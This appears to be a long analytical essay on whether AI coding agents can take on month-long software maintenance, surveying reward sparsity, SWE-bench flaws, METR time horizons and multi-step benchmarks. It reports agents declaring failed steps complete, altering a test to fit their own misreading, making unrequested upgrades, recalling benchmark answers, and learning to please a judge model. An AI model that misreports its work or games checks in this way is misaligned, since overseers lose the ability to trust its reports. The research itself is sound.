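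However, the billing program is about five times too big for a current context window, so the agent must still choose what to read. Even the right material may not be enough, since the new programmers on Naur's compiler had the relevant documentation and missed the point of it. Models may read better than those programmers did, but the complaints Amodei mentions are weak evidence of that. Customers complain about the jobs they attempt, and if few of them give an agent a month-long change, few will discover its limits on such work. Amodei also sells the product, although he claimed only that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough", and said that Anthropic was working on continual learning too.

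Amodei expected longer context windows to help and called them an engineering problem. The company has to train models on longer inputs and fit the intermediate results in its chips' memory. Patel objected that models handle very long inputs less well. Amodei attributed this to developers training models at one length and then serving them at a greater one. Training on longer inputs would count as extension on the report's scale.

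Written notes would take less space than the program. Suppose the billing team records ten decisions a week for three years, at 200 tokens each, including the reasons. That makes

10 × 50 × 3 × 200 = 300,000 tokens,

which fits in a current window but takes up nearly a third of it. An agent would do better to retrieve the relevant notes, and then it can miss one just as it can miss the nightly report. The team must also have known which decisions would matter. Nobody may think to record a reason that everyone on the team takes for granted.

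Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied below Patel's essay, doubted that memory was the main obstacle in software. He wrote that agents in June 2025 could not match people given three hours for a task, usually because they were bad agents or confused. This could be tested by comparing agents with capable engineers who are equally new to a program. If the agents do worse, missing experience cannot explain that part of the gap. If they match the newcomers and lose only to people who have maintained the program for years, Patel's explanation becomes much more plausible.

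Weights that change with experience would be the most far-reaching kind of new method on the scale, but there may be an intermediate form. A co-author of *AI 2027*, also replying to Patel, described a company that fine-tunes an existing model, meaning it trains the model further, every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. The learning algorithm could be an old one, but the weights would no longer stay fixed after release, so this could count as either a new method or more frequent use of an existing one.

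### One bug in exchange for another

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, gave an example of unreliable coding in a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user reports the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first, and the two can keep alternating.

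In a short session, the first bug and its repair are still in the context window, so longer memory alone would not prevent this mistake. A harness could prevent this particular loop by adding a test for every bug the agent fixes and rerunning all the tests after each edit. Sutskever named no model or program and gave no frequency, so his example shows only that the failure happens.

He offered two possible explanations, both about training. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, or developers may take training tasks from the benchmarks on which they want a new model to look good. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours. He said models generalise "dramatically worse than people". If he is right, practising on small programs will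 not teach a model to maintain large ones, and developers would have to train it on large changes directly.

### The price of a reward

A model must do a lot of work before it can learn from a large change. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, Sutskever explained, the model may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of actions to produce a solution, and it learns nothing until that solution is graded. Patel (2025) had made the same point about agents that operate a computer through its screen, which might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether they had succeeded.

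Suppose a company can afford a million hours of agent work, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, and computing cost is proportional to this time. The agent makes 16 attempts at each task. The 10-minute tasks are hard ones that the agent passes half the time. The 100-hour tasks are ordinary month-scale work for an agent whose 50% time horizon is 12 hours. The agent's chance of passing one of these is 0.3% if its failure rate is constant, and 8% if the rate falls with k at 0.6, as Ord's later analysis supports.

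| | 10-minute tasks | 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Graded attempts | 6,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Different tasks | 375,000 | 625 |
| Chance that an attempt passes | 50% | 0.3% to 8% |
| Tasks with both passes and failures | almost all 375,000 | about 30 to 470 |

The last row matters because the training formula uses R − b, the reward minus the average. If all 16 attempts fail, both are zero and the weights do not change. The same compute therefore yields between 800 and 12,500 times as many useful tasks when the tasks are short. The reward from a long task is also harder to learn from. If an agent does 99 hours of good work on the currency change but overlooks the nightly report, its reward of zero counts equally against every action in the attempt.

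The gap shrinks as agents improve. An agent with a 50% horizon of 100 hours would pass some attempts and fail others on nearly every one of the 625 long tasks, and the ratio would fall to 600. More computing power would then make it possible to use more tasks. If preparing each task takes an engineer a month, 625 tasks would take about 52 years of engineering time, which a large AI company could afford.

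Whether 625 tasks would be enough depends on how much a model learns from each. A person who works 11 months a year for 40 years completes at most 440 month-long projects, and many engineers become good at such work much sooner. Scarce rewards are therefore a serious obstacle only if a model learns far less from each project than a person does. Sutskever said that current models learn relatively little from each long attempt. Greenblatt agrees that models learn less per example than people and are worse at judging their own work, but he calls both shortcomings differences of degree and thinks they are improving.

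### What a passing test leaves out

Even an unlimited supply of long tasks would train the wrong habits if the verifier measured the wrong thing. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce correct behaviour, some of which extend the program's design naturally while others are patches stuck onto it.

In the billing program, an agent could create a single data type that stores each amount with its currency and refuses to add yen to dollars. Or it could insert a special check for yen in each of forty files. If both versions pass the test suite, both receive a reward of 1, so training favours neither design. If adding the checks takes fewer steps and breaks fewer old tests along the way, attempts that do so will pass more often, and training will make that approach more common. When the company starts to accept euros the next year, an engineer only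 has to add one currency to the first design, but has to find and edit the forty files again with the second. That extra work doesn't affect the reward, which the agent's attempt received long before.

Training could take into account how hard a program is to change later. A company could have fresh agents make ten further changes, of ten hours each, to every finished version, and base the original agent's reward on how many of those changes pass their tests. That would double the agent time for each 100-hour attempt, and the reward would depend partly on luck in the later work. The verifier would still be a test suite, but the company would be scoring something different, so this would count as a modest new method by the test for novelty adopted earlier.

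### Other sources of reward

Real projects already contain many long changes. A code repository's history records each edit and usually the tests that accompanied it, so a developer can restore an old version, ask an agent to make the change that the engineers made next, and grade the result with their tests. This would be an extension of the current training method, since only the tasks are longer. The history also shows which designs later needed repair, but only for code that people wrote. If an agent solves the problem differently, there is no record of anyone maintaining its version.

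Byrnes's main argument counts against training a model to copy the engineers' edits instead of grading its new attempts. He thinks that a model trained by imitation can reproduce what a person does at a given stage of learning, but not how the person learns over years. So a model could learn to write edits like those of an experienced maintainer without gaining the ability to become one on an unfamiliar program.

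Developers can also manufacture tasks. They might take a program that handles several currencies, delete its support for yen and the related tests, and reward an agent for restoring that support. The deleted tests can be used to check the agent's work, and one program can supply many such tasks. However, the remaining code still has the data type that attaches a currency to each amount, so the agent doesn't practise the difficult part, reorganising a program that assumed dollars throughout. A more realistic task would start from the dollar-only version, but somebody would have to write its tests.

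Another model could grade the design, but this would count as extending existing methods only if current models can already recognise good structure in a 20,000-line change. The judge must also remain accurate when the agent is trained to get good grades from it, which Greenblatt names as one of the two things that models do worse than people. An agent rewarded for changes that look tidy to the judge may learn to make changes that only look tidy.

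Sutskever's preferred remedy is a value function, a part of the system that estimates how well an attempt is going while it is still under way. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows the move was bad before the game ends. If the agent passes 8% of its 100-hour tasks, and a value function could recognise every doomed attempt after 10 hours, the average attempt would take about 17 hours instead of 100, and the same compute would allow more than five times as many attempts. Patel objected that intermediate states in programming are hard to value, because a programmer often has a wrong idea, goes back and tries something else. Sutskever replied that this objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

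A value function for month-long changes would have to learn which early choices lead to failure from the same scarce long attempts. On the scale, it would be a new training method for the same kind of network. Sutskever thinks it would only save time, since developers could do the same things more slowly without one. He does not think it would fix poor generalisation, which he considers the more fundamental problem.

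Companies may instead keep adding skills one at a time. *Large Language Models Are General*, a letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, describes how laborious this is. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng nevertheless expects piecemeal improvement, with some generalisation, to continue rapidly even without a breakthrough. Patel, quoted in the forum post *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), sees the same practice as a sign of what models lack, since people don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they might use. Greenblatt answers that once a model learns a skill, every copy has it. That works well for browsers and common programming tools, which millions of customers share, but less well for the billing program, because only one company can use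 what a model learns about it.

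## Tests of one change at a time

Ng expects models to gain skills piece by piece as developers train them on each one. Repairing a single fault in an existing program is the skill with the most ready-made practice material, because public repositories hold a long record of past repairs and their tests. Models' scores on such repairs have risen so steeply since 2023 that two leading benchmarks lost most of their usefulness within about two years.

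### Repairing one reported fault

SWE-bench takes its problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a fault report with the change that resolved it. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before that change, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, so they catch regressions. The model solves a problem only if every test passes.

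When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model solved about 2% of its problems. That figure was probably too low, because many of the problems were faulty. In 2024, reviewers flagged 38.3% of a sample for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, according to *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026). OpenAI therefore had three engineers check each of 1,699 problems and released the 500 soundest as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score on these was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

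OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company then stopped reporting the benchmark. Engineers had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called "get\_annotation", which the fault report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve legitimately.

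The other reason was recall. The fixes are public, and OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some fixes or problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Those 31 problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the score on a set of 500, slightly more than the whole gain of the previous six months. Recall probably explains much less of the earlier rise, since the fixes were already public when the best model solved 2%.

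### The replacements

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI designed to be harder. Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 problems, some of which might take a professional days, from 41 projects that include business software. The public set has 731 problems, all from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale Labs calls these licences a legal deterrent to training on the code.

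On the public set of SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software flagged suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 broken. A parallel review by coding agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

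The audit casts doubt on the top score as well as on the failures. If the engineers were right, the public set has 482 sound tasks, but a pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes. At least 105 passes, or 14 percentage points of the score, must then have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete change passes, but the engineers chose this as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. To pass the others, the model must have met requirements that the description left out or misstated, by guessing them, inferring them from the surrounding code or having seen the solution. Even if the model passed all 249 broken tasks, it must also have solved at least 338 sound ones. That is about twice the total of roughly 170 passes at the earlier score of 23.3%, so broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise.

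Newer benchmarks try to avoid these faults. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks covering 91 active projects in five languages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, explains that DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects, so no public solution exists. Hand-written verifiers check what the program does rather than how the code achieves it. Every model runs in the same simple harness, without internet access, and tries each task four times. The score is the share of attempts that pass, and running out of time or context counts as a failure.

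Tests need to cover many projects because success can vary widely between them. *Junior Architects with Shaky Logic* (Staron, 2026) summarises a study in which GPT-4o and two small open models tried to reproduce 212 real changes to eight open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Success ranged from 0% on some projects to 60% on others. Results from these models are weak evidence about current agents, but the spread is a reason to distrust any single average.

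FrontierSWE sets much longer tasks. The September 2026 version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, has 34 tasks, twice as many as the first version, and gives an agent up to 20 hours for each. Examples include rewriting the version-control program Git in the language Zig and training a weather-forecasting model, which are closer to translation and building than to modifying existing programs. Unlike SWE-bench, FrontierSWE scores each attempt from 0 to 100%, and its headline number is the average over five attempts per task. This is not a solve rate, because an agent could average 60% by completing three fifths of every task and finishing none.

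### How METR computes a time horizon

Pass rates on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and each benchmark becomes useless once models pass nearly everything. METR's time horizon expresses ability as a length of task instead, which can in principle keep growing. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. For most tasks it pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

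S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

The table's figures through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current suite of 228 tasks. METR corrected a modelling mistake shortly afterwards, so later versions differ somewhat. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's post in Planned Obsolescence, and the last figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

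| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

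The intervals widen because the suite has few long tasks. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and used estimates for the rest. Five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Two later analyses test the reliability of METR's time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours anywhere from 7 to 37. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the data to determine how human time relates to difficulty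 for an agent. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth overstates the models' improvement, but the growth since early 2025 is in the range where longer tasks are harder for them.

The human times come from people who are new to the task and have the same instructions as the agent. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. The results therefore bear on Greenblatt's doubt that missing memory is the main obstacle in software. The best agents now succeed about half the time on METR tasks so long that people succeed well under half the time. That makes it less likely that agents are simply confused or bad at long work, so missing experience may explain more of the remaining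 gap. However, METR's tasks are self-contained and have defined success criteria, so they require little of the local knowledge needed to maintain the billing program.

### Half the time and four times in five

Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. These two horizons determine the curve that gives the model's predicted success at other task lengths, with β at about 0.84.

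| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 12% | 170 hours |

The first and last rows are rough extrapolations. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. No task in the suite is anywhere near 170 hours long. On this curve, reaching the engineering-complexity milestone of 80% success at 170 hours would require a 50% horizon of about 880 hours. The two curves Ord considered give 530 and 1,100 hours.

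An agent rated at "at least 16 hours" can thus fail one three-hour task in five. An engineer who needs the currency change to work the first time cares about the upper rows of the table, where the task lengths are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6's individual results show the same pattern. Of 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once but only four reliably, according to Cotra's post.

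A 50% success rate can average together tasks with very different chances of success. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps with the mixed third if a verifier can pick out a good attempt, but it doesn't help with the tasks the agent always fails. An engineer who could predict which group a task belonged to could get reliable work from the agent by choosing its tasks accordingly, but METR's averages don't show whether anyone can make that prediction.

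### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

All these figures depend on automatic grading. In August 2025 METR compared such grading with its own staff's reviews of one model's code on 18 tasks. The model scored substantially lower when the reviewers judged the whole change than when tests graded it.

METR repeated the comparison with outside reviewers in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change into their project, without knowing who or what had written it.

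The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which maintainers had accepted when they were first submitted. This time they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The models scored on average 24 points lower after this adjustment than they did with the automatic grader, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

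The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing changes that had passed the tests. Some were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the reported problem. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its code did not solve the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

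Rejections for broken or missing behaviour count directly against reliability, because the agent either caused a regression or failed to do what the report asked. Rejections for style don't, but code that ignores a project's conventions makes the next change harder. METR doesn't attribute these problems to a fundamental limit. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments as a human contributor would, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. If so, closing this gap would take a better harness rather than a new method.

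The human repairs in the study were also small, changing about 17 lines on average, less than a thousandth of the 20,000 lines in the engineering-complexity milestone. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. METR saw signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was only marginally significant and mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were state of the art when released.

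A newer benchmark grades changes by this standard. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the current edition has 150 tasks and grades each change against hidden tests and a maintainer's checklist, which covers correct behaviour, regressions, cleanliness and the project's conventions. Training on good design would need this kind of grader, but at 40 hours a task, preparing the 375,000 short tasks of the earlier training example would take 15 million hours, or 7,500 years of one person's work.

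### What the gains came from

As far as outsiders can tell, most of the progress in these scores came from extending existing methods. Models got better at repairing faults as companies used more computing power and gave them more graded practice, and nobody found a limit that could be distinguished from flaws in the tests. By 2025, language models could make working changes to real programs, contrary to what a sceptic might have claimed in 2023.

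The pace of the gains is less clear evidence for extension. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can quickly multiply a small reinforcement-learning budget, but a large one can grow only about as fast as total spending. If this explanation is right, the acceleration came from adopting reinforcement learning on a large scale. By the earlier test, that method was new when companies first used it to train models on verified code. Its success since then supports extension, but its introduction is an example of the kind of new method the other side thinks is needed.

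The gains are also concentrated on tasks that have a verifier. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Progress on some tasks in the new suite is still exponential, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Organising a program so that later changes are easy also requires judgement, and SWE-bench does not score it.

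More basically, none of these benchmarks tests how easily an agent's finished work can be changed later. A SWE-bench agent starts from code that experienced maintainers wrote and kept in order, makes one change, and never works on the result again. If it repairs a fault in Django with an ugly special case, the next problem still begins from the maintainers' clean version. FrontierSWE allows 20 hours instead of a few minutes, but it also grades the work only once, at the end. An agent that scattered checks for yen across the billing program would not lose points for it. In a benchmark where each step starts from the agent's own earlier code, such as the one by Zeng and colleagues, the agent would have to add euros to the code it had already written.

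## Tests of many changes in sequence

Multi-step SWE, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps on one codebase. Each step is a complete request, such as moving a Lua interpreter from version 5.3 of the language to 5.4. An agent has two to four hours per step and a median of 16 hours per task. After every step, a hidden verifier checks the new behaviour and, in most tasks, retests the behaviour from earlier steps. An agent must pass every step to solve a task.

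The 18 optimisation tasks use libraries such as FFmpeg, from which Zeng and colleagues removed the fast versions of some functions. The agent has to speed up one group of functions per step without changing the output. The 18 feature tasks follow the releases of real projects. In the 20 version-upgrade tasks, the agent builds a program to an early version of a standard and then updates it to meet later versions. In the 13 migration tasks, the agent moves an old application to newer languages and frameworks without changing its behaviour.

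Nine models tried each task four times. These are the results for the five best and the weakest:

| Model | Attempts that solved the task | Tasks solved at least once | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
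| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Every model failed every attempt at 38 of the 69 tasks, and 16 of those 38 are version upgrades. The migrations most closely resemble the currency change, because the agent has to alter an existing program while preserving most of what it does. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did best on them, each succeeding in 10 of 52 attempts (19.2%).

Solve rates on the optimisation tasks are a poor measure of regressions. The library's output was still correct in 94.3% of optimisation steps, and 88.2% of the failed steps had correct output but were slower than the reference solution. An engineer would often be happy with such a change.

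### Why the steps are not independent

Claude Opus 5.5 passes 56.8% of its steps. If the steps were independent, it would solve a task of the median length, eight steps, with probability

0.568^8 ≈ 1.1%.

Many tasks are shorter than that, and averaging over the lengths of all 69 tasks raises the figure to about 2%. The observed rate of 18.5% is roughly nine times as high, so successes must cluster.

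Part of the clustering is between neighbouring steps. Across all nine models, agents pass 70.2% of the steps that follow a passed step and 14.1% of those that follow a failed one. Consider a simple model in which 40% of first steps pass, which is about the rate in the first fifth of a task, and each later step has a 70.2% chance of passing if the previous one passed. Averaged over the actual task lengths, agents would then solve about 4.5% of tasks. They solve 8.7%, so the link between neighbouring steps does not fully explain the clustering either.

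The remaining difference probably comes from some tasks being easy or hard for a given model throughout. Repeated attempts support this. If all tasks were equally hard for Claude Fable 5.1, four attempts with a 17.8% success rate would solve 54% of them at least once, but the model solved only 24.6%, so it tends to succeed on the same few tasks each time. Gemini 4 Argon is less consistent, since it solved 27.5%, compared with the 35% expected from four attempts at 10.1% if all tasks were equally hard.

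An agent that fails one step may fail the next for several reasons. Most verifiers re-test earlier behaviour, so a fault the agent doesn't repair automatically makes the next step fail too. Broken code may also make the new work harder. Or the agent may be bad at this kind of program, and would have failed the next step even if it had started from correct code.

Multi-step SWE can't separate these explanations because it has no comparison run in which each step starts from correct code. Zeng and colleagues list such a baseline as future work. In one task, the agent implements 14 successive versions of the Ethereum blockchain's rules. Of 36 attempts, 13 to 16 passed each of the first seven steps, but only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three. Either the harder cryptography introduced in those last versions or accumulated faults in the agents' code could explain the drop.

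### How attempts fail

Running out of time explains few of the failures. 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the models the median failed step ended with more than an hour left. Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 of the agents' final reports and had Claude Opus 5.5 label them without seeing the verdicts. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

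A model's report that it has completed a step is some evidence that the step succeeded, and reports from stronger models are better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 fails 43% of all its steps but only 26% of those it reports as complete without reservation. For Grok 4.7, the figures are 86% and 82%, so its reports provide almost no evidence of success.

Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. On a task to build a layout engine for web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests contained 2 layouts with floats, and the hidden tests contained 22. On a mail server task, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written, although the correct specification was in its workspace. An agent bases its tests on its own reading of the request, so code that follows a misreading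 passes them. In the billing program, an agent that wrongly assumes refunds use today's exchange rate will write a test that expects today's rate.

The attempts that passed the same steps tended to use an external check. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a successful run by Claude Opus 5.5 built an existing conformance test program from the local package registry and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing run by Gemini 4 Argon tested against only one other implementation. In one of the migrations, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed where the application sent two web requests. Another run made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid it.

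Both kinds of run lasted about the same amount of time. More time might have helped the failing agents, but these runs don't test that, because the agents seldom used all the time they had.

### The same change from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that Multi-step SWE lacks. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, and each episode is a series of three real changes from a project's history. The agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' version of the earlier changes and once from its own. The request, the agent and the hidden tests stay the same, so the difference between the two success rates measures the effect of building on the agent's own work instead of the developers'.

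Pan and colleagues ran 1,996 pairs of runs using five coding systems, including Claude Code, and two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents passed the new change's own tests 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2 points). The loss grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs in a pair start from identical code, the rates differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance doesn't explain the later loss.

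The loss is larger, 14.0 points, when a success also requires that all tests from earlier changes pass. The table uses this stricter definition.

| State of the agent's code before the new change | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

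The whole loss comes from the two thirds of cases in which the agent's code already failed an earlier test. Part of the loss is true by definition, since an agent that inherits a failing test and doesn't repair it cannot succeed. But agents in these cases also passed the new change's own tests 7.6 points less often. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues then removed the few cases where the agent had already made the next change by accident or where the check couldn't run. In the remaining 619, agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code, with an interval of −0.5 to +6.1.

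In one example, an agent's mistake spread from one change to the next. The project reads files that list changes to code, and the agent had to make it accept the same content as plain text. The agent split the text into lines in a way that lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. The next request was to accept text in a second place, and the agent copied its faulty logic there. The same agent solved the second request when it started from the developers' code.

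Another example resembles the forty scattered checks for yen. The agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which had removed a name that the library used. The developer defined the name again for the whole module, while the agent replaced it only where the request needed it. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Later, the project's developers added code that relied on the module-wide definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. Such cases don't dominate, though. Where all earlier tests had passed, 36 changes succeeded only when they started from the developers' code, and 53 only when they started from the agent's.

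If this result holds for larger programs, agents' working code is good enough to build on, but agents lack a dependable way to notice when their code fails. In terms of the argument about accumulating errors, the weak point is the share of errors that a check catches and the agent repairs. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests of all earlier changes before they declare a new one finished, which would only require a better harness. But in SWE-Maintain, the developers or the researchers had written those tests. At a company that leaves a program to agents, someone other than the agent would have to write tests for every new feature, or the agent would have to learn to find its own misreadings.

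The 647 favourable cases are also easier than the rest. When they started from the developers' code, agents succeeded on 54.3% of these cases and 23.7% of the others. The paired design controls for difficulty within each group, but it can't show that agent-written code would be equally sound on harder changes, where agents seldom left all the earlier tests passing.

### What an outside check is worth

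Cuadron and Gupta (2026), two Amazon researchers, made a similar comparison with stronger models and longer chains in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They built BOBA-Bench from the histories of 140 Python projects. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, and the developers' own changes for one chain total about 8,200 lines, or about 410 per request. Agents handle each request in a fresh conversation and are not told whether they passed. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times.

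Starting from correct code, the agents completed 95% of requests. They completed 51% of the chains, ranging from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. If errors were independent, a 95% success rate would produce twenty successes in a row 36% of the time. The observed figure was fairly close: in about 40% of attempts, every request passed when first submitted and nothing broke afterwards. In the other completed chains, the agent repaired faults before the end. The rate at which requests failed, 3% to 6%, did not fall as a chain went on, which is consistent with Ord's original constant rate. Chains still differed in difficulty. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 16% of them and no model completed another 16%.

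Models completed nearly as many requests on checked code written by an agent as on the developers' code, with a gap of no more than 4 points for any model. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 95.9% of requests on its own checked code and 96.5% on the developers'. Unchecked faults did much more harm, since requests on a broken program failed about twice as often as requests on a working one. Claude Opus 5 completed 61.1% of new requests when three or more of the earlier requests they built on had failed, compared with 95.8% when none had. These results make the SWE-Maintain finding more credible because they show the same pattern over 20 changes with the best models available.

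Cuadron and Gupta also asked models to judge finished implementations, and the models were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers then told the agent whenever a request failed verification, without further detail, and gave it one chance to repair its work. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Agents repaired only a tenth to a third of their failures after this message, and a quarter to a half when it named the failing test. The repairs also broke working tests, raising the share of chains in which this happened by 3 to 9 points.

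Detecting failures is therefore not enough. An agent that fails 5% of requests must immediately catch and repair about 78% of its failures to complete 80% of 20-request chains. A 20,000-line project would take 49 requests of this size, which raises the required share to 91%. Agents in the experiment repaired at most about half of their failures, even when told which test had failed. Without repairs, they could still complete 80% of 20-request chains if they failed about 1 in 90 requests instead of 1 in 20.

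More training of the current kind might do that. Cuadron and Gupta's procedure for turning project histories into chains is partly automatic and gives a test result after every request, so a developer who trained on such chains would have 20 rewards per chain instead of one at the end. This training would reward agents for noticing faults that hidden tests can expose. Sutskever's doubts about generalisation apply to whether the habit would carry over to the nightly report.

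### New features alongside new regressions

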